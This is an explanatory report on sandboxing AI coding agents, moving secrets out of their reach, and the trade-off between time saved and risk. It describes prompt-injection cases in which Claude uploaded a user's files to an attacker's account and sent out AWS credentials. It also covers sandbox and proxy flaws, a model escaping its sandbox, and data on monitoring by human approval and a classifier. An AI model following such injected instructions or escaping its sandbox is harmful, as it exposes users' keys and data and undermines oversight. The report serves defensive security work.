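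Cutting off the network is much easier than filtering it. Codex blocks network access by default for the commands it runs, and its web search normally uses a stored index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. But OpenAI explains that users who turn the network on get unrestricted access unless they also enable a separate filter. Many users will turn the network on the first time a package fails to install.

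Network filters usually work by domain name. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which Anthropic says allows only approved domains. That restriction doesn't apply to Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. Domain names are also awkward to filter by, because connections go to numerical addresses, and whoever controls a domain can change the address it points to. Codex checks for this, but OpenAI says the check reduces the risk without eliminating it.

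Even a filter that works as designed can let data out, because a single domain serves many customers. Cowork's filter had to allow Anthropic's own servers, since the product can't work without them. Anthropic describes a reported attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly."

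Anthropic now regards approving a domain as permission to use everything the domain offers. Its fix was a second proxy that lets requests reach Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. This works for a service whose traffic the sandbox's maker understands in detail, but nobody has done the same for every package registry and code host a developer might approve.

An approved server can also pass data to an unapproved one. In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running untrusted code. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that an agent could exploit the way servers check digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one and carry data out. The sandbox itself never communicates with the attacker. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used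 the flaw, but Vercel had no fix at the time and, according to AIR, didn't yet know how to make one.

Even an imperfect filter is worth having, because training the model can't cover every case. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code that included a step to read the user's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was little to mark it as an attack. A filter that blocked the unknown address would have prevented the credentials from being sent, as would a policy that denied access to the credentials file.

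### Judging a given sandbox

Sandboxed agent products protect very different things, so asking only whether an agent has a sandbox is not enough. The owner first has to decide what the sandbox must stop. Limiting what the agent can write is enough to protect the system from damage, but to prevent data theft, the sandbox has to completely block either reading the data or sending it out. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking vendors which programs outside the sandbox trust the files that an agent writes, which privileged local services it can reach, and which commands skip approval.

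The owner can easily test some of this at home by putting a file with a made-up password next to the real keys and asking the agent to display it, then asking it to load a page from a domain that isn't on the approved list. If the agent can do either, the sandbox isn't blocking that action, even if the documentation says it does. The test is worth repeating with the file tools as well as shell commands, and after updates. Passing it shows that the settings are right, but not that the sandbox would stop a skilled attacker.

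If an agent runs unattended overnight, whoever controls it has about as much time as GPT-5.6-Cyber needed for its last escape. Trail of Bits therefore recommends limiting how long agents run and giving each task a fresh environment, which also removes anything an attacker left behind. Over months, how quickly the sandbox is updated matters more. A sandbox that was sound in the spring may have a published flaw by the summer, and the Trail of Bits tests suggest that a capable model can start exploiting such a flaw within weeks, even if nobody has published a working attack.

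The prices of such flaws give a rough idea of who can afford to break a sandbox. Google paid $250,000 for the kernel flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber tried first (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, a flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and Rashidi notes that contestants also demonstrated flaws in Claude Code and Cursor, all through ordinary use. These rewards aren't market prices, but they suggest that breaking a virtual machine costs several times as much as breaking a coding agent's own defences. An attacker probably wouldn't spend either sum to get the 10,000 customer records held by the freelance developer's client, which are of modest value, but both sums are small compared with what a thief could take from a bank. Once a flaw is public, using it against a machine that hasn't been updated costs almost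 nothing.

| Against whom | What is probably enough |
|---|---|
| An honest agent that makes mistakes | An operating-system policy that also blocks reading outside the project |
| An injection left for any agent that comes along | The same, with the network off or limited to a few addresses, and current software |
| A determined attacker who relies on published flaws | A microVM or separate machine that gets security updates within days |
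| A determined attacker who can find or buy unpublished flaws, or a malicious agent as skilled as GPT-5.6-Cyber | No sandbox on a machine that also holds the secrets |

These are judgements, since no study has tested all of the combinations. They assume that the owner leaves the settings alone, but protection is often lost when owners change them. Codex's defaults protect the freelance developer well against changes outside the web shop's folder and against direct uploads by shell commands, although the AWS key stays readable. If the developer then turns on full internet access to install one package, the sandbox won't stop a hijacked agent from reading the key and sending it away.

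## Moving secrets out of the agent's reach

The freelance developer could turn on full internet access and still keep the AWS key safe by moving it somewhere the agent can't read. Moving secrets limits what a thief gets if the sandbox fails, and it often takes less work than making theft harder with a stronger sandbox.

### Copying a key and using it

A hijacked agent that can read a key can send the attacker a copy, which works from any computer until it expires or the owner revokes it. If the agent can't read the key but can get another program to log in with it, the attacker can use the key only through the agent, and only until the session ends.

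ssh-agent is a good example. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in virtual machines, can give an agent access to the ssh-agent on the developer's laptop. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that programs in the sandbox can then request signatures but can't copy the key, so a hijacked agent can log in wherever the key works, if the sandbox's network rules allow the connection.

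Preventing the copying of secrets helps most against thieves who act slowly. The thief at Grafana Labs took more than two days to start changing the company's code, and few agent sessions last that long. But an attacker needs only one login to copy a database, or to add their own public key to a server and keep access after the session ends.

The measures below are in rough order of effort.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
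|---|---|---|
| Separate user account or machine | Reading the developer's private files | Theft of anything copied across |
| Key limited to one repository | Access to other repositories and servers | Copying and changing that repository |
| Token that expires in minutes | Later use of a stolen copy | Fast, automated use |
| Key held in hardware | Copying the key | Logins while the device is plugged in |
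| Hardware key that needs a touch | Logins while the owner is away | Logins the owner approves by mistake |
| Credential proxy | Copying the key | Harmful requests to approved services |

### Separate accounts and narrower keys

Unix permissions separate an agent from its user if the agent has its own account. Sandvault, a tool listed in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, runs Claude Code, Codex and other agents under a separate macOS account. The agent can't open the developer's private files, but it can still open files that every account may read. The two accounts also share a kernel, which a separate machine would avoid.

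The new account starts without any keys, but the agent needs a credential to upload code or download a private repository. Copying the developer's usual SSH key to it would undo most of the benefit, because that key opens every repository the developer can reach.

A narrower credential is better. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee describes a setup from August 2026 that uses an expiring GitHub token limited to one repository. The token can read and write code, issues and pull requests, but can only read the results of automated jobs. If an organisation owns the repository, one of its administrators has to approve the token.

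Lee also gives the agent its own SSH key for signing commits. GitHub lets users register a key for signing only, so a hijacked agent could sign a malicious commit with the key but couldn't use it to log in. Lee loads this key into a separate ssh-agent that holds no other keys. The commits carry the name "Micah Lee (agent)". A hijacked agent could change the name, but the signature would still come from the agent's key.

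### Tokens that expire

Short expiry times protect owners who don't notice a theft. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment works for another seven and a half minutes on average, whereas a leaked key with no expiry date can keep working for years.

An automated attack can easily use a stolen token before it expires. A thief who needed 127 seconds, as in ThreatDown's GitHub case, could use about 86% of stolen 15-minute tokens in time. In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust reported a flaw in Codex that could have exposed users' GitHub tokens. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) notes that those tokens were short-lived.

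Expiry also does little if the agent can get a new token. Cloud providers' command-line tools often store a login and use it to fetch temporary credentials, so an agent that can run the tool can keep renewing its access. The stored login therefore has to stay outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes can run the token-fetching command on the developer's own system, where it keeps the token for 55 minutes by default.

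### Keys held in hardware

A hardware key, such as a YubiKey, is a small device that stores a private key and signs logins itself. The device never releases the private key, so malware that copies the whole disk still can't log in from elsewhere.

Malware on the laptop, or a hijacked agent running under the developer's account, may still be able to log in while the device is plugged in and unlocked. Lee keeps a personal login key on a YubiKey and doesn't connect it to the agent's sandbox.

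Many devices can require a touch before each signature, so an agent running overnight can't log in with the key because nobody is there to touch the device. The protection is weaker during the day. Most of these devices have no screen to show which server the login is for, so a hijacked agent could request a login just when the owner expects to upload code. A single touch can also open an SSH session in which the agent runs any number of commands.

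Hardware keys don't protect plain-text secrets, such as most npm tokens and API keys. They can protect the login to a website, but not the cookie that the browser stores afterwards. A YubiKey would stop a thief from copying the freelance developer's SSH key, but it wouldn't protect the AWS and npm credentials, which would do more damage if stolen.

### Credential proxies

Every agent that uses a commercial model needs at least one secret, the key for the model's provider. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that a malicious agent could leak this key, so the owner has to hide it from the agent even though the agent needs it to work.

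A credential proxy keeps a secret out of the agent's reach by adding it to a request after the request has left the sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent holds only a placeholder for the key. When it contacts a service such as GitHub, a proxy on the developer's laptop checks the destination, looks up the real key and writes it into the request. Cloudflare (2026) added a similar feature to its hosted sandboxes in April.

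Docker's proxy overwrites any credential already in a request's authorisation header. This should also block the trick used against Claude Cowork, in which an injection supplied the key to the attacker's account. If the attacker's key is in that header, the proxy replaces it with the developer's, and the upload goes to the developer's account.

The proxy can't detect why the agent is making a request, so a hijacked agent can still delete a repository if the token allows it, or run up a bill with the model's provider. A proxy can reduce this risk by checking what a request does before adding the key. PyPI's *Docker-based sandbox environment for running Claude Code with isolated credentials* describes a small project, Foundry Sandbox, that makes such checks and has separate rules for Git. Git rules could let an agent upload to a new branch, for example, but not to the main one.

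Some secrets don't fit this design. Docker's list of built-in services includes GitHub and several model providers, but not AWS or npm, the two that matter most to the freelance developer. An npm token should work with an experimental feature that replaces a placeholder anywhere in a request. A service that publishes or sends back what it receives could reveal the real value, so the feature is safest with services that do neither. It can't handle an ordinary AWS secret key, which never appears in the request because the client uses it to calculate a signature. The developer should keep the AWS key out of the sandbox, or supply temporary credentials with few rights when a task needs AWS access.

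A proxy on the laptop also depends on the sandbox, because the real keys are still on the same machine. An agent that escapes may be able to read them where the proxy stores them. Vyskočil and colleagues say that Terok, their open-source system, is not meant to stop container or microVM escapes. If the agent runs on a separate machine, the owner can run the proxy elsewhere, so that even full control of the agent's machine doesn't reveal the keys.

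### Keeping the agent outside

In Docker Sandboxes, the whole agent runs inside the virtual machine. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a different arrangement that he developed with the AI research lab Prime Radiant. Claude Code, Codex or the open-source agent Pi runs on the user's Mac but sends its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. The commands can reach only the folders the user has shared. They have no network access by default. If the user turns it on, a proxy limits them to approved addresses and adds the API keys to their requests.

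The agent's login to its model provider stays outside the sandbox, where the project's code can't read it. A poisoned package that steals everything it finds during installation would get the contents of the shared folders but not that login. Willison also prefers this design because the agent can't modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a clear boundary is easier to check.

Willison and Prime Radiant released three prototypes on 16 November 2026. One emulates a PC inside Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, and the other two use Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine. All three work with the same agents. Willison (2026) says on his blog that the main aim was to make local models safer to try. Smaller models make more mistakes and are easier to hijack.

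The design protects the user only if every action goes through the sandbox. Willison's command for starting Pi switches off the agent's built-in tools, because a file-reading tool running on the Mac would have the user's full access. Extensions and hooks could bypass the sandbox in the same way. The shared project folder is also a way out, since the user's editor may act on settings that the agent has changed there.

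O'Shei (2026) notes in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* that many projects need a database or an internal service for their tests, and that when those tests fail inside the sandbox, developers are tempted to open one connection after another until little isolation is left. A small web shop would be safer putting a test database with invented customers inside the sandbox. This takes some work but keeps the real records away from the agent.

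Hosted products increasingly use the same split. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp among the companies that have recently released such platforms. Rivet sells software in this field, so it has an interest in the trend, but the number of large companies on the list makes the trend believable.

### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

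A proxy that holds all of a developer's keys is a valuable target, and a mistake in it can expose every key. On 30 November 2026, *CVE-2026-136998*, from the security company Endor Labs, disclosed such a mistake in Docker Sandboxes. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the company, had found that a malicious add-on could make the proxy send a developer's real key to an attacker.

The add-ons, called kits, contain the configuration for an agent. Each kit lists the services it needs and the addresses that should receive each key. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, Docker Sandboxes asks for approval and records the approved addresses. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy never checked those addresses again. As long as the developer had approved the service, it sent the key to whatever address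 the latest version of the kit specified.

Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. The first version of the kit requested access to Anthropic's address and got approval. Kennedy then replaced it with a version that named a test server, and the proxy sent the key there without requiring new approval. The log recorded an allowed connection but not the key. The approval remained in force even after the developer deleted the sandbox.

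The flaw was present from 15 September to 30 November, when Docker released a fix in version 0.55.0. Thirteen built-in integrations used the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Nobody has reported an attack that exploited the flaw. In a description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker rates the severity as medium and says an attack requires the developer to have already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. People who used only Docker's built-in agents were therefore not exposed.

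SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their approvals and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. But the log didn't record that the proxy had added a key, so a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anyone who ran a third-party kit during those eleven weeks should probably replace their keys even if they notice nothing suspicious. Docker's documentation says kits in an older format receive the keys they request without recorded approval, so users should still be careful about whose kits they install.

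Even with the flaw, the proxy was safer than leaving keys in environment variables. An attacker needed the developer to approve a kit and run its malicious update, whereas any hijacked agent can read an environment variable. The damage depended on which key the developer had stored. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox by default, and a typical GitHub token lets whoever holds it change all of the owner's repositories. Lee had warned against both in August and recommended a separate, limited token for each sandbox, which would have limited a thief to one repository.

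### Limiting what injected text can make an agent do

A hijacked agent can still misuse a well-protected token, for example by adding a back door to the repository it is meant to repair. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by basing the agent's permissions only on the user's request, so that text the agent reads later can't expand them.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model reads outside text, such as an email, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before each action. A malicious email can still supply false data but can't add a step to the plan.

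Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev note in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) that CaMeL's tests covered web and email agents, not programming. A coding agent's steps depend on what it finds along the way, so its plan is hard to write in advance. Their own design, CapScope, fixes the agent's permissions but not its steps.

Before the agent reads any project files, CapScope has a model predict which files and commands the task will need, based on the user's request and a list of file names. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a set of permissions outside the agent's control. Each permission covers one kind of action (reading, writing or executing) and includes a test that the file path or command must pass. CapScope allows an action only if it passes the test in one of the agent's permissions for that kind of action.

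The main agent can give a helper agent part of its task and some of these permissions, but never any beyond the original set. Suppose one helper runs the tests and another edits the code. If a fake message in the test output contains an instruction to add a new signing key to a source file, the helper that reads the message can't make the edit. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block that edit, because the task requires editing source files.

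Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python bugs. They hid instructions in five kinds of places, including READMEs and test output, and ran each combination three times under four sets of rules:

| Rules | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added limits | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
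| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the attacks relied on ordinary project work, such as running a script already in the project. CapScope stopped most of them even though the model tried to carry out the attack in 34 runs. All three attacks that got through were in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically.

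CapScope fixed four fewer bugs than the agent without limits, a difference that could be due to chance. In three of its seven failures, the tests passed but the run reached its time limit. CapScope had withheld a permission that the repair needed in only two. The limits had a larger effect on speed. Runs took longer partly because the model often repeated a forbidden action after a refusal, which a user who was watching could have stopped.

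These results come from one inexpensive model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and five simple repairs. Larger tasks are harder to predict from a list of file names, so CapScope would probably block more legitimate work on them. A stronger model might attempt fewer of the injected actions.

CapScope also doesn't keep files secret. It allows search commands that can reach outside the project, and a permitted test command can run any code the project contains. To protect an SSH key in the home directory, a developer would still need to use a sandbox or move the key.

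### Fixing one bug in a private repository

Suppose the freelance developer wants an agent to fix a bug in the client's web shop. The agent currently runs on the laptop under the developer's account and can reach all the secrets listed earlier.

The developer moves the agent into a virtual machine with a fresh copy of the repository, because the usual project folder may contain a .env file that isn't part of the repository. Following Lee's example, the developer creates a GitHub token that works only for this repository and expires in a week, and a separate key for signing commits. A proxy holds the token and the key for the model's provider. The developer limits network access to GitHub, the model's provider, and the npm registry, and uses invented customer data in the tests.

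| What a thief could reach | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's source code | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's other repositories | Yes | No |
| The client's two servers | Yes | Not directly |
| The AWS account | Yes, with administrator rights | Not directly |
| The npm package | Yes | No |
| API keys in the project folder | Yes | Only if someone committed them |
| Browser sessions and password store | Yes, though the store is locked | No |
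| Changes to the shop's code | Yes | Yes, through the agent, until the token expires |
| The model provider's service | Yes, with a copied key | Only through the agent |

The "after" column applies only if the sandbox and the proxy both work. The entries for the servers and AWS are "not directly" because the thief might still reach them through the code. If every change to the repository goes live automatically, a hijacked agent could upload a back door, which the client's own systems would then install. Automated tests with access to AWS would create a similar route. The developer can close both routes by reviewing each change before any system with valuable credentials runs it.

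With that review in place, the earlier high estimate falls from $376,700 to about $30,600. Almost all of that is the $30,000 of work the developer would lose if the client left because of the stolen code. The rest is up to $500 of model use and an hour to replace the token. The developer's own loss was only about $33,000 to begin with, so the changes mostly protect the client and the people who install the npm package.

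To fix a single bug, the agent doesn't need a GitHub token. The developer can download the repository, let the agent edit the copy, review the result and upload it from outside the sandbox. This takes a few more minutes than letting the agent open a pull request. A hijacked agent could still try to leak the code or hide a back door in its changes, but it would have no GitHub credential to misuse.

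## What the agent is worth, and compared with what

It takes the freelance developer a few extra minutes to have the agent fix the client's bug on a separate copy. Letting the agent work directly on the laptop, with everything in reach, would save only those minutes. The agent may save a whole afternoon compared with fixing the bug by hand, but it would save nearly all of that time working on the separate copy too.

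The gain from a risky arrangement is its value minus the value of the next safer one that can do the same task. If an agent on the laptop saves 3 hours and an agent on a rented server saves 2 hours and 50 minutes, running it on the laptop saves an extra 10 minutes.

| Arrangement | Time it saves | Set-up | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | None | None | Work the person has no time or skill for |
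| Chat model without tools | Some, but the person copies code and error messages back and forth | None | Run the tests, or read files that nobody pasted in |
| Agent on the user's machine, with a person approving every action | More, but the person has to stay at the keyboard | Minutes | Work while the person is away |
| Unattended agent on a remote or spare machine | Most | Minutes for a vendor's hosted version, hours for a home-made one | Reach local devices, private networks and files that nobody copied over |
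| Unattended agent on the user's own machine | Most, with no copying | Minutes | Very little |

The hosted versions need little work because the vendor has already built the protections. For example, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a credential proxy in Claude Code's web version that lets the agent upload only to the branch the user chose.

### Willison's case for and against unattended mode

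When an agent runs in unattended mode, nobody approves its individual actions. In a talk published as *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025), an audience of Claude Code enthusiasts cheered when Willison said they should always use the setting that turns off permission prompts, but not when he then said they should never use it.

He argued that Claude Code without prompts feels like a different product, because the user can give it a hard problem and go and do something else. He had finished three projects this way in 48 hours:

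- He wanted to run DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text in images, on a small NVIDIA computer with an awkward processor. Claude Code got it working in 40 minutes with three further prompts, while he had breakfast.
- From his phone, he had Claude Code work out how to run Python in a WebAssembly sandbox on a server.
- He had it convert SLOCCount, a program from 2001 that estimates what software cost to write, so that it runs in a web browser.

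His objection was prompt injection. He advised the audience to assume that anyone who gets text into the model's context fully controls what the agent does next.

The three projects are good evidence for unattended mode but weak evidence for using it on an everyday machine. The first ran in a fresh container on the NVIDIA computer. The second and third ran on Anthropic's servers, though Willison later moved the third to his laptop. He recommended sandboxes, preferably on someone else's computer, where an attacker could do little worse than steal his source code, most of which is public.

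Willison didn't follow this advice himself. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), he admitted that he mostly ran Claude directly on his Mac without permission prompts, despite being "the world's foremost expert on why you shouldn't do that." He said he did it because it was so convenient, and that he tried to keep instructions from untrusted projects away from it. If someone who knows the danger so well still avoids a few minutes of extra work, other users probably will too, so a safer arrangement has to be nearly effortless or people will stop using it.

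### How much agents speed up work

In the best-known trial, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. They mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR (2026), the developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable, so they thought AI had made them faster.

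That result is now mostly of historical interest, and so are two earlier, more positive ones. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites trials in which programmers worked 56% faster or produced 26% more, but notes that these trials tested code completion and chat, not agents.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take AI 2 hours and a person 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150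 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Neither trial covers the models released since the spring of 2026. In May, METR (2026) wrote that agents could finish some software projects that take a person days or weeks. An average saving of 4% or 18% is the wrong estimate for such a project.

Two smaller experiments compared an agent with a weaker AI tool, which is closer to the choice an owner faces. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students had 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which offers chat and code completion, and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands. With the agent, their solutions were 35% more correct and took about half as much of their time. The agent saved time largely because it could debug code and set up complicated software by itself, which a chat model without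 tools can't do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a small browser game. Half used an agent, and half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines at a time. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend their game with only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the others. An ordinary chatbot would have helped more than this deliberately limited one, so the agent's speed advantage would have been smaller.

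The loss of understanding also matters for security. In the earlier bug-fix example, the developer has to review the agent's changes before they go live, and a developer who doesn't know the code is less likely to notice a back door. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's edits automatically understood their code least, and those who accepted them file by file understood it best. But the file-by-file group also knew more to begin with, and each group had only six or seven people.

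A developer can't look up a reliable average for how much AI assistants improve productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every situation.

### Time saved and value gained

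Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the benefit, because people take on different work once an agent makes it faster. METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the gain in value. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two speed-ups.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes a day. The original day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a speed-up of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

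The range widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same method gives 67% for the old tasks, 200% for the new ones and 124% for value. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Willison's three projects fit this description. He called them "side quests" and said none had been a priority, so he would probably never have done them by hand, which would have taken far longer.

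METR (2026) also examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff in January 2026. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. One person's sample of eight code changes included three or four that they wouldn't have made without AI, and these accounted for almost half of the estimated time. The person with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once, which is hard to do while approving every action.

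When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong such estimates had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains.

Code output is a poor measure for the same reason. METR (2026) considered a report that Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code. In the simplest version of METR's model, overall productivity rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of working time that people spent coding before AI. If that share was a quarter, eight times the code makes someone about 1.7 times as productive. Epoch AI likewise warns that engineers without AI would build less, or build something different, so the time needed to reproduce their current output by hand overstates the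 time AI saves them.

Adoption figures are even weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it and that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Hours of use reflect time spent as well as interest, and the developers in METR's first trial would have added to such figures while working more slowly. People may also choose agents because the work feels easier, which is a real benefit but doesn't mean they finish sooner.

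### What approval costs and what it protects against

If a developer answers 100 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, approvals take about 17 minutes a day. The bigger drawback is that the developer can't leave or concentrate on anything else. The prompts are meant to let the developer catch dangerous commands before they run.

People rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from the roughly 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and at some point saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after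 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study to support replacing human approval with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own keys were at risk. But the command was clearly dangerous, and a real attacker would try to disguise theirs.

Independent research also suggests that attention fades. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises studies of browser warnings, which found that people notice a warning less after seeing it many times. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. These reviewers were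 judging finished code, which gave them more information than a one-line command would.

In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, but the more concerned ones didn't approve actions more carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers of safety-critical systems were, if anything, less careful than other developers.

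Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. It also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong.

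Approval is therefore a weak defence against a deliberate attack. If the testers' results carry over, a person would miss about 86% of dangerous commands, and 95% late in a long session. An attacker can also hide the danger from the person approving. In the README example, the approval prompt would name an ordinary install script, which would then carry out the theft. A developer could catch this by reading every script first, but that would take up much of the time the agent saves.

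The classifier did much better in the same experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 89.6%. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, an improved version of the classifier still missed 7% of attacks. Claude Code now uses the classifier by default on most plans, so an unattended agent usually has some supervision unless its owner turns the classifier off.

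Fewer prompts may make the remaining ones more useful. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session with 60 prompts would have about ten, well below the number at which the testers had almost stopped noticing. People also pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic says that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. A developer who wants to stay involved should probably approve the plan, let the sandbox handle the commands, and review the changes at the end.

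The third arrangement in the table, approving every action on the laptop, is hard to recommend for any task that a remote machine can handle. It takes more of the developer's time than running the agent remotely, and it leaves the keys within the agent's reach.

### Tasks that need the user's own machine

Anthropic argues that coding agents are of limited use without access to the user's files, shell and network. This is true of the project's files, but an agent seldom needs to run on the computer where its owner also reads email and keeps cloud keys.

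| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Working on a private repository | A copy of the repository, on any machine |
| Running tests that use a database | Usually a test database with invented records |
| A job that runs overnight | A machine that stays on, which a laptop often doesn't |
| Building an iPhone app | A Mac, which can be a spare or rented one |
| Testing a phone or circuit board | A computer the device can plug into, often a spare one |
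| Using a company's internal service | A machine that the company allows on its network |
| Repairing the laptop's own software | The laptop |
| Using data or licensed software that can't leave the laptop | The laptop |

Willison suggests generating invented records with a button that creates a hundred users with made-up names, or one user with the unusual data that causes a bug. An agent can write most of this in a few minutes.

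Some local connections are harder to replace. When Anthropic put the first version of Cowork in a virtual machine, tool servers that needed a database or another program on the user's computer still had to run outside it. Access to private networks is also hard to replace, because many companies allow only laptops they manage to connect. Running the agent on a second approved machine would protect the keys on the first, but a hijacked agent could still attack anything else it can reach over the network.

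For work that must be done on the laptop, the next safest arrangement may be a chat model. To repair a broken installation, the developer can paste in the error message, read the suggested commands and run them by hand. This is slower than letting an agent do it, but such repairs are usually short. If the work takes days, as it might when writing software for a device that can't be moved, an agent on the laptop could be worth a lot more.

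### The freelance developer's gain

Suppose the freelance developer would spend 20 hours a week coding without AI, works 48 weeks a year and values an hour at $100. The hours saved below are assumptions, based loosely on Chen and colleagues' finding that an agent took about half as much of the user's time as a chat and completion tool.

| Arrangement | Hours saved per week | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
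| No agent | 0 | $0 |
| Chat model without tools | 4 | $19,200 |
| Agent on the laptop, with every action approved | 9 | $43,200 |
| Unattended agent on a rented server | 11.5 | $55,200 |
| Unattended agent on the laptop | 12 | $57,600 |

The agent on the laptop appears to be worth $57,600 a year, but it saves only half an hour a week more than the agent on the server, and that extra time is worth $2,400 a year. If the server takes eight hours to set up and $20 a month to rent, avoiding those costs raises the laptop's advantage to $3,440 in the first year and $2,640 in later years. Using a vendor's hosted version would probably cut the set-up cost.

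The disagreement between the productivity studies has little effect on this difference, because the same model does the work in both places. Even if agents saved the developer only 4 hours a week instead of 12, a developer using the server would still spend about half an hour a week copying files and fixing connections. The studies matter much more for deciding whether to use an agent at all.

The half hour is the assumption to check, because if the server delayed the developer by an hour every working day, the laptop's advantage would be about $24,000 a year before set-up and rent. The developer can test it by using the server for a week and writing down every delay that wouldn't have happened on the laptop.

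## Weighing the gain against the expected loss

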